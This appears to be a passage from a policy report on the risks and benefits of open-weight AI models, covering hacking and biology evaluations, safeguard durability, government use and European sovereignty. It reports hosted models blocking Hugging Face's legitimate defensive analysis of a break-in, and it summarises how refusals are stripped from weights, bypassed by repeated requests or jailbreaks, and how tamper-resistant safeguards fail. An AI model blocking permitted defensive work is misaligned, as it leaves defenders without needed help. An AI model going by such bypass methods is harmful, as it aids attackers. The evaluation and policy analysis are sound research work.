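Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 with most of these measures. According to Baptista and Chen, the company added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. The screening and monitoring can protect Z.ai's own service, but someone who runs the weights privately gets only the training.

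A company that hosts the model for others can restore the missing safeguards, but a user who dislikes them can choose a less careful host or rent chips and run the model privately. Renting 16 H200 chips costs $55 an hour, so two days of private use costs about $2,600. Cloud companies don't normally inspect what their customers run.

### How cheaply people remove refusals

In 2024 Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in *Badllama 3* that he had removed the safety training from two versions of Meta's Llama 3. The 8-billion-parameter version took one minute and the 70-billion-parameter version took 30 minutes, each on a single chip. At the H200 price above, half an hour costs less than two dollars. The edit that Arditi and colleagues tested on 13 models left most other abilities intact. Most people who want a model without refusals can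 simply download one, because hobbyists post altered versions of popular models online.

K3 is too large for most hobbyists to alter, but a hacker may not need to. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. GLM-5.2 refused none of 10 longer tasks that required writing a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. CAISI left the model's own safeguards in place, so the results show only how easy misuse is without altering the weights.

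Other testers had similar results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that repeating the request a few times overcame the refusals. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the government results are consistent with theirs.

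A security tester and a criminal ask for the same exploit. A hosting company can block the request for everyone, which hurts the tester, or check who is asking. Once a model has been downloaded, its developer cannot check who is using it.

### How far open models trail the best closed ones

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates the lag at four to seven months. For each open model, AISI's researchers looked for a closed model that did about equally well on the same tests, then counted the months between the two release dates.

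The evaluation used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, the easiest meant for someone with a technical background and little hacking experience, and the hardest for people with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

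The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks and this one had no defenders. In 2025, its researchers measured a lag of six to ten months.

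The open models were also cheaper. One long attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

Later tests mostly agree with the estimate. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI compares scores across several hacking benchmarks and places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has seen so far from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier cited outside data that put the gap in general AI abilities at four to eight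 months.

The absolute capability of open-weight models rose quickly during the same months. In July, British and American testers ran Kimi K3 on the same simulated network (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. In a separate test of 41 tasks involving flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average.

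Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new networks with stronger security. Less than five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners, anyone could download a model with similar results on these tests.

Closed models have also improved. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, which has no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). If the lag between closed and open models stays the same, an open model will be able to solve it in the first half of 2027. AISI is uncertain how the gap will change, and the November rule on chips could widen it.

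The lag between open and closed models is also a poor measure of what an attacker gains. In the joint test of K3, the researchers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to see their full ability. A criminal with an ordinary account gets those models with the safeguards on, so an open model that trails by five months may already be the most useful one available to him.

### Biology

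There is less evidence on biological weapons. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, the model answered more of them than American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so its test measured the model's willingness to answer, not how useful the answers would be. The joint test of K3 covered only hacking.

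OpenAI ran a more demanding test when it was deciding whether to publish gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) assumed that users would retrain the model for harm, so they trained it to be as capable as they could at biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI already hosted, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. This is the right test for a release that no one can reverse, because it measures what a hostile user could make from the published model.

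A lack of good answers may not be what stops most people from making a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI assistance completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are considerably better, so the results are less reassuring about the next release than about the models tested.

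### Misuse on record

The clearest documented harm from downloadable models is the creation of child sexual abuse images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted in one month on a single dark web forum. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal. Offenders were using openly available image generators on their own computers, where no company could see the requests or close an account.

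Records of hacking with open models are harder to interpret. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to generate commands to run on an infected computer. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access even though the weights were public.

Criminals also abuse closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that one person had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, some of them in health care, and extort money from them. The company banned the accounts and built a tool to detect similar behaviour, which may have prevented later attacks but did not prevent these.

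These records probably understate the misuse of private copies. Companies can detect abuse on their own servers and sometimes publish what they find, but nobody has logs from a criminal's machine. Investigators who seize the computer may find the model, but they often won't know that AI was used.

### A worked example of marginal risk

Marginal risk is the difference between two amounts of expected harm:

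marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes everything else an attacker could use, such as search engines, hired experts, hosted models with weak safeguards and open models already published.

Moonshot tested several models on exploiting real software flaws, and Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1 Flash scored 85.7 per cent. The table makes a rough comparison by subtracting each older model's score from Moonshot's figures for two versions of K3.1 Pro, the one it released and the one it trained without removing hacking material.

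| Compared with | Its score | K3.1 Pro as released (81%) | K3.1 Pro without the cuts (90.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | +47.7 points | +57.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | −4.7 points | +4.8 points |

On this test, the new model added nothing to what an attacker could already download from DeepSeek, while the uncut version would have added about five points. The new model looks much more dangerous when compared with K3, but the comparison with DeepSeek is the correct one for a decision about a single release. Scores are still an imperfect measure of harm, and Moonshot designed the test.

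A weakness of this way of counting is that every release becomes part of the next developer's baseline. The best open model's score on Moonshot's test rose from 33 to 86 per cent without any developer needing to move far ahead of its rivals, though the starting score may have been higher if an untested open model was better than K3. A government that judges each release against the previous one could approve all of them and end up allowing a level of capability it would never have chosen.

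Marginal risk also depends on who the attacker is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what the fixes repaired and built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after the team spent around $100,000.

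An intelligence agency could already attack Firefox this way, so GLM-5.3 added very little to its abilities. Before GLM-5.3, someone without the skill needed special access to a restricted model. The $1,000 figure is a little misleading because the team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a test environment and running preliminary trials. But one person with money or talent can do that work once and sell or share the result. The attack doesn't harm people who already have the update, so the researchers want browser makers to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

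The companies that served GLM-5.3 to the researchers, including Z.ai, could have stopped the work, but none refused a request. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. A government worried about GLM-5.3 could start with these companies.

### What NTIA concluded in 2024, and what has changed

In its 2024 report on open weights, NTIA assessed marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models and other technology. It concluded that the evidence was not enough either to justify restrictions on publishing weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and be ready to act.

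The conclusion was reasonable at the time, but the evidence on hacking has changed a great deal. Open models can now build working attacks on a widely used browser and match a closed model that the US government considered dangerous enough to switch off. The lag has also shortened, which gives defenders less time to prepare. There is still no good evidence of how much extra harm people are doing with these models outside the laboratory.

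The US government has only partly followed NTIA's advice. CAISI's tests of Chinese models are the kind of monitoring NTIA asked for, but the administration exempted American open models from its August review. Restrictions on American developers would achieve less now than in 2024 because most of the strongest open models are now Chinese.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that the model still lacks it if a user removes the safeguards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models resisted much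 of this further training, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps. The filtering did not noticeably reduce unrelated abilities.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the prompt or the model can look it up with a search tool. The method is therefore better at stopping a user who lacks the information than one who has it and wants help applying it. The models were also about 400 times smaller than K3.

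Filtering seems to work better for biology than for hacking. Few people need detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can remove it with little effect on customers. Skill at finding software flaws overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which is what customers pay for. Even after Moonshot's cuts, K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's three networks.

Moonshot may also have started too late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the new model is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in the training Moonshot added afterwards. Cutting material from that added training could not remove what K3 had already learned. The cuts still helped because they kept the release below what DeepSeek had already published.

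### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive retraining. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusted the weights so that the attack would fail. They reported that the safeguards lasted through hundreds of steps of real fine-tuning.

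Qi and colleagues (2024) re-examined tamper-resistant defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Some failed after small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. An attacker with a private copy can try any number of variations unnoticed, so a defender has to anticipate all of them. If a model released as tamper-resistant turns out not to be, the developer can't repair the copies already downloaded.

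AISI's researchers think no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. For now, tamper resistance is better understood as a way to make attacks harder, though nobody can say confidently how much harder.

### Defenders and the Hugging Face break-in

People who protect computer systems need models that will handle attack code. The example that supporters of open weights cite most often is Hugging Face's response to a break-in at the company in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spent a weekend moving through several of the company's computer clusters. Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring alerted the company to the break-in.

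The company confirmed that hosted models blocked its analysis of the attack and that it used GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. No stolen credentials left its systems during the analysis, which would have been an advantage even if the hosted models had allowed the work.

After the incident, Hugging Face recommended that defenders choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before an attack happens, but added that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". David Sacks went further, writing that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks Chinese models perform, according to Fortune (2026). Sacks is right that the guardrails impaired defenders in this case, but the incident cannot show that removing them for everyone would help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face makes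 its money from open models, though its account of the incident does not depend on that.

The break-in itself had nothing to do with open weights, because the OpenAI models responsible were closed ones.

Hosted providers can also help defenders by verifying who they are and then relaxing the safeguards for them. Fasano and colleagues write that vetted organisations in Project Glasswing used an early Mythos model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That is a far larger result than any known from open models. But a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may never be approved, and an organisation that applies on the day of an attack will probably get access too late. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai used this argument for GLM-5.3, saying that smaller security teams should have tools like Mythos too.

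Attack research can also make the target more secure. To break into Firefox, GLM-5.3 combined the flaws Mozilla had already fixed with an unpublished one. The Epoch team reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in its 27 October release. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall, and nobody has measured it. Defenders are at a disadvantage where updates are slow, because an attacker can use a new model the day it appears, while a hospital may need months to replace the software on its scanners.

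### Which harms depend on revocation

Revoking access prevents harm only if someone notices the misuse, the person responsible loses access, and that person has no good substitute. The table applies these conditions to the cases above and to two others that critics often raise.

| Harm | Would revocation prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Phishing messages and simple fraud | Hardly. Small, old models are good enough, and people already have copies |
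| Hacking by states and well-funded groups | Hardly. They have experts and can run or train their own models |
| A single fast attack by someone with a hosted account | Rarely. The provider usually finds out afterwards |
| A long campaign by an unskilled hacker | Often, until an equally capable open model appears |
| Abuse images made on a private computer | It would have, but the older image generators are already out of reach |
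| Help with a biological weapon, discovered only after release | Yes, and nothing else would work as well |

Open release probably adds the most harm today through the kind of misuse in the fourth row. A provider that sees an account attack one hospital and then another can stop the third attempt, but no one can do that when the attacker runs a private copy of K3.1 Pro. The last row is hypothetical, since no public test has found an open model with that ability. It is also the strongest reason to test a model thoroughly before publication, because a mistake there would be permanent and could put an enormous number of people at risk.

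A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can revoke access to that model, but not to models that other developers have released. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro on its servers, hackers could still have downloaded V4.1 Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test.

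## Protection from one's own government, and governments as users of open models

A government that decides which models are too dangerous to publish may itself misuse AI. It can use a model to spy on or deceive its citizens, and it can abuse its power to restrict models by targeting people it dislikes. Supporters of open weights therefore argue that having a copy of a model protects people from their own government as well as from foreign ones.

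### Trusting the licensing authority

*Who Guards the Model?*, a Compound Security Unlocked newsletter essay about the United States, accepts that nobody can recall published weights and that some models could do great harm. But it argues that most proposals for controlling models assume that the danger comes from outside, from China, terrorists or criminals, and that the American government protects the public from it. It contrasts this with the US Constitution, which divides power because officials may abuse it.

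In the author's view, the abuse would probably come through ordinary administration. Officials could reward friendly companies with licences and delay licences for others. They could stretch the definition of a dangerous capability from biological weapons to disinformation and "extremism". If three or four companies run all the capable models, officials need to pressure only those companies. It would be much harder to pressure thousands of universities, newspapers and town councils that hold their own copies.

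Events in 2026 support this fear. Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a letter from their own government, and in August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. Officials who misuse their power over government purchasing could also misuse a power to grant licences.

But citizens' own copies of a model limit only some of a state's powers. The essay's worst case is a government that runs a closed model with a compliant company and feeds it tax, immigration and location records. Citizens with their own models could not stop that. The author also wants stronger controls on models that have shown catastrophic abilities, and in the United States the government the essay warns about would presumably decide which models those are.

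### What a copy can do against the police

When the dissident in Gladstein's example runs a model on her laptop, no provider logs her use, and the state cannot alter the model's answers remotely. The police can still seize the laptop, and the government can block download sites, restrict chips, and regulate what she does with the model.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI mostly regulate people who provide it to others. A provider whose public service could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. The rules exempt organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public. An engineer in Beijing can therefore run DeepSeek's weights at home without filing anything, but if she puts the model on a website for her neighbours, she becomes a provider. China's censorship laws still apply to anything she writes with the model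 and posts.

Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill to ban imports of Chinese AI models would have applied export law's criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison, to people who obtained the models. A download could have counted as an import. Police would have struggled to find private copies, but prosecutors can choose whom to charge under a rarely enforced law. They could have charged a journalist, for example, using her downloaded copy as evidence.

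A local copy therefore protects a citizen best where private use is legal and the police need a good reason to search a home. People under the harshest governments have neither protection, though they have the most to gain from private use.

### A provider that refused: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that host models can protect citizens by refusing to serve a government, which publishers of open weights cannot do. Anthropic did this in February 2026, in the dispute that led to the judge's August ruling.

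The American military already used Anthropic's models widely, including on classified networks, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts ruled out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei (2026) gave the reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle but considered today's models too unreliable for them.

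The Pentagon replied that the limits were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Amodei had the better argument on surveillance, because he was complaining that the law permits too much. The Pentagon's stronger argument was that a supplier should not have a say in how it fights, and Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the government.

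The dispute then moved quickly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes all but the last of these dates from a later court opinion.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, orders "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
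| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders its removal within 180 days |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court upholds the exclusion |

Amodei said officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to force the company to remove the limits. He pointed out that the government was calling Claude both a security risk and essential to security. In late February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic (Associated Press, *Judge*, 2026).

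Two courts examined the Pentagon's labels under different laws and reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin found no sign that officials feared sabotage. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Lin allowed the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but not to order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or to tell contractors that they could not do unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

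In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way. He held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. The statute defines a supply chain risk partly as sabotage or other manipulation that could disrupt a system. On Katsas's reading, limits that a supplier openly builds into its product can support a finding of supply chain risk, so any provider with similar limits could face the same treatment.

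Katsas's account seems to conflict with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, although the disagreement Katsas describes may have come after that statement. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

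The Pentagon found other AI models soon after the refusal. On 10 September, eight days after its 180-day limit ran out, Emil Michael, a senior official, said it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake and praised the replacements from OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic kept its own model out of two uses and made the Pentagon spend about six months replacing it. But it could not stop the military from buying a model elsewhere on less restrictive terms, so a refusal protects citizens much better when every capable provider makes it.

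If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, the Pentagon would not have needed the company's agreement. It could have run the model on its own classified servers and trained away the refusals. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* suggested in 2024, on preliminary evidence, that open models could benefit the military because they would reduce its dependence on a single vendor and let more contractors compete to retune a model as conditions changed. A licence could still forbid certain uses, but the developer could not see a breach on a classified network.

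### Governments that already use open models

Most of the public evidence comes from China. Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick of CSET studied thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. Their paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes requests for DeepSeek models to help control groups of drones, translate and analyse intelligence, and support "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack".

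These documents show what military units asked for, not what they received or how well it worked. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot measure the scale of use. According to the version of its report in BusinessWorld, Reuters found DeepSeek in a dozen military tenders from 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen in one, but could not verify every tender that other researchers had collected.

Those researchers were from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. Its *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of procurement documents that called for DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Some Chinese military experts found that one DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and others worry that open-source components could expose code or leak data.

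Chinese police have also begun to use DeepSeek. Some forces are testing it in video surveillance to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds and to predict trouble. Most of these projects are still pilots, and officers mainly use the model to draft documents. The trend matters more to citizens than the current scale, because the police already have the footage and records, and a model lets them go through all of it at low cost.

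A million messages of 100 tokens each contain 100 million tokens. At the 11 to 16 cents per million tokens that SemiAnalysis calculated for K3 on a large, busy system, reading them all would cost roughly $11 to $16. That estimate is based on coding work, which probably costs less per token, but even at ten times the price, a police force could use the model to read a million messages a day for under $200.

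OpenAI came across a surveillance tool of this kind in early 2025. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users were writing sales pitches and fixing code for software that monitored social media. The users claimed that it sent reports on protests in the West to Chinese security services, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”*. OpenAI banned the accounts but could do nothing about the other companies' models that the tool ran on, apparently including a version of Meta's Llama. Meta did not confirm that its model was involved, and nobody outside has established that the security services used the tool.

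The best-documented propaganda case is CopyCop, a Russian network. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, traces more than 300 fake news and political websites that the network set up in 2025, mostly to weaken support for Ukraine. The report identifies two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 that the network probably ran on its own servers to write the articles. One article still contained the model's note about its "rewrite". Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers.

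CopyCop appears to have used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which the dissident could also run on her laptop. CopyCop's advantage over her came from money, hundreds of websites and a network of influencers.

### Who gains more

How much open weights help someone depends on what that person or government could use without them.

| User | Without open weights | What open weights add |
|---|---|---|
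| A dissident | Hosted models that a government may block or read | Private help from a small model |
| A security service in a country with no AI industry | Foreign hosted models whose providers can close its accounts | A strong model that it can run and retrain itself |
| China's military | Domestic developers that Beijing can instruct | Little from Chinese models, more from foreign ones |
| The American military | Several willing American suppliers | Freedom from suppliers' terms, for a somewhat weaker model |

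The table suggests that powerful states gain the least from open weights because they already have developers at home. Beijing would still have DeepSeek if the company stopped publishing weights. But Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges it very likely that Chinese military intelligence has also adapted foreign models, including Meta's, which it might have had trouble obtaining if their weights had not been published.

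Security services in smaller authoritarian countries gain much more, and so do the dissidents they watch, though not equally. Renting enough chips for K3 costs about $480,000 a year. An interior ministry can easily afford that, and could use K3 to search the phone records of everyone who might have helped a dissident. The dissident cannot afford it and has to use a weaker model, for example to write a leaflet.

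Publication still lets the ministry use a model without a foreign provider's approval, and lets her use one without relying on a provider that the ministry can threaten. It mainly helps her if the ministry could have got a comparable hosted model from a less scrupulous provider than Anthropic, which is increasingly likely as more companies sell capable models. If providers would have refused, publication probably helps the ministry more.

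Chip controls do little to correct this imbalance. A police force that only wants to run K3 needs far fewer chips than the threshold in the November rule on remote access, so other export rules would have to stop it from getting them.

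## Europe's search for independence from foreign governments

European governments worry about Washington much as the dissident in Gladstein's example worries about her own government, because they rely on services that someone else can monitor or switch off. Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) reports that Europe imports more than 80 per cent of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States. Three American companies control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

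AI sovereignty is a country's ability to use and govern AI without another state being able to cut it off or dictate terms. The Commission, the EU's executive, has a wider aim, "technological sovereignty", which includes developing the technology in Europe. When a French hospital downloads Kimi K3, France gains some AI sovereignty but does not gain a company that can make the next model.

### Surveillance, sanctions and shutdown

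The oldest of these worries is that American authorities will read European data. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft fought it in court. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, if they receive a valid warrant or other legal order for a particular case. Separately, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers without individual warrants.

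In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He said under oath that he could not, but added that it had never happened. American authorities clearly have the legal power to demand such data, but there is little public evidence that they have used it against European public bodies. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids this problem for its prompts, because no American provider holds them, though any patient records it keeps with an American cloud company remain just as exposed.

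Europeans also fear that sanctions could cut a person or institution off from everyday software. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions covered the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss service. Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending its services to the court, but acknowledged being in contact with it during the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection".

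Both accounts can be true, since the court kept its Microsoft services while one man lost his account. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him, so the case is weaker evidence of a remote "kill switch" than many headlines suggested. But American companies are generally forbidden to provide services to a person under American sanctions, so officials did not need to send Microsoft an order like Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

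To keep Khan's email running, the court needed other office software and a host outside American jurisdiction. An open-weight model would not have kept it running. The court later chose openDesk, an open-source package made for German public offices. The European Commission has also set up a collaboration system based on openDesk, according to its *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026).

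In June 2026 European users, along with everyone else, lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that days earlier Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. Britain is among America's closest intelligence partners, so other allies had little reason to expect better treatment.

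### The reaction in European capitals

The Commission responded cautiously. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that officials were studying the effects on European users (Euronews, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, called for cooperation on advanced AI and described Europe as an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*, 2026).

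French bodies used stronger language. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, called the suspension a step towards making such cut-offs normal and urged states and companies to get control of their digital dependencies. French leaders wanted faster support for Mistral. The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty and blamed years of European hesitation.

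Researchers agreed that Europe had a problem but disagreed about how to solve it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Some wanted large joint investment in European AI. Others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access to foreign models through contracts and trade policy.

Contracts would have done little in June, because they could not release Anthropic from an order backed by criminal penalties. Trade policy gives Europe more leverage, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Trade threats could discourage another order, but they take weeks or months to work and would hurt European companies too. Lutnick's letter took effect the same evening, and trade threats could not restore a hospital's access that quickly.

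### The June package and its progress

The Commission had published its main plan on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. It contained two proposed laws and two strategies, one of them on energy. The table lists the parts that matter most for AI, along with related measures already under way.

| Measure | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open source strategy | Promote open-source software and AI models | Published, but not binding |
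| Cloud and AI Development Act | Grade cloud services by their independence, guide public purchasing, add data centres | Proposal before the European Parliament and the Council |
| Chips Act 2.0 | Support chip design and manufacturing in Europe | Proposed in June |
| AI Factories | Give researchers and small companies cheap or free access to public computing centres | 19 centres, opening gradually |
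| AI Gigafactories | Provide enough computing to train leading models | The Commission said in June that a call for tenders was imminent |
| AI Act | Regulate AI models and products, with lighter duties for some open-source models | In force since 2024, with duties applying in stages |

The Commission received more than 1,600 submissions while preparing its open source strategy, which it also calls a strategy for "open digital ecosystems". Most of the measures concern ordinary software, such as office programs, operating systems and digital identity. The Commission also promises to support open-source AI models with "appropriate safeguards" and to support open software for the public computing centres. It names Mistral's open-weight models as a sovereign alternative to closed ones. But its definition of open source requires public source code, which publishing weights does not provide.

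In the strategy, the Commission plans emergency mirrors of critical source code and software packages, so that Europeans keep access if a foreign site goes offline. Extending this plan to weights could be useful, because a European mirror of the most widely used open models would reduce the damage of an American order against Hugging Face. Storage would be cheap, since a thousand models as large as K3 would take up about 1.6 petabytes, which a modest data centre can hold.

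The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act deals with the companies that run the software. The Commission justifies it by citing foreign laws that require providers to hand over data and the risk that a foreign government's decision could interrupt a service. The act would create four levels of assurance for cloud services. The criteria include who controls the service and its software, where its equipment and staff are, and how it processes "AI inference data" (roughly, what users type into a model and what it answers). Each member state would have to assess which level its public services need. For example, it could require a high level for patients' notes but not for a museum's opening hours.

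Public buyers would also have to consider, in some circumstances, how much a bidder contributes to the European cloud and AI industry. In *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), FSFE, an association that promotes free software, welcomes the proposal's principle that public buyers of cloud and AI software should put open source first. The proposal would require public bodies to make software bought with public money available for reuse, but FSFE fears that buyers could exploit loopholes.

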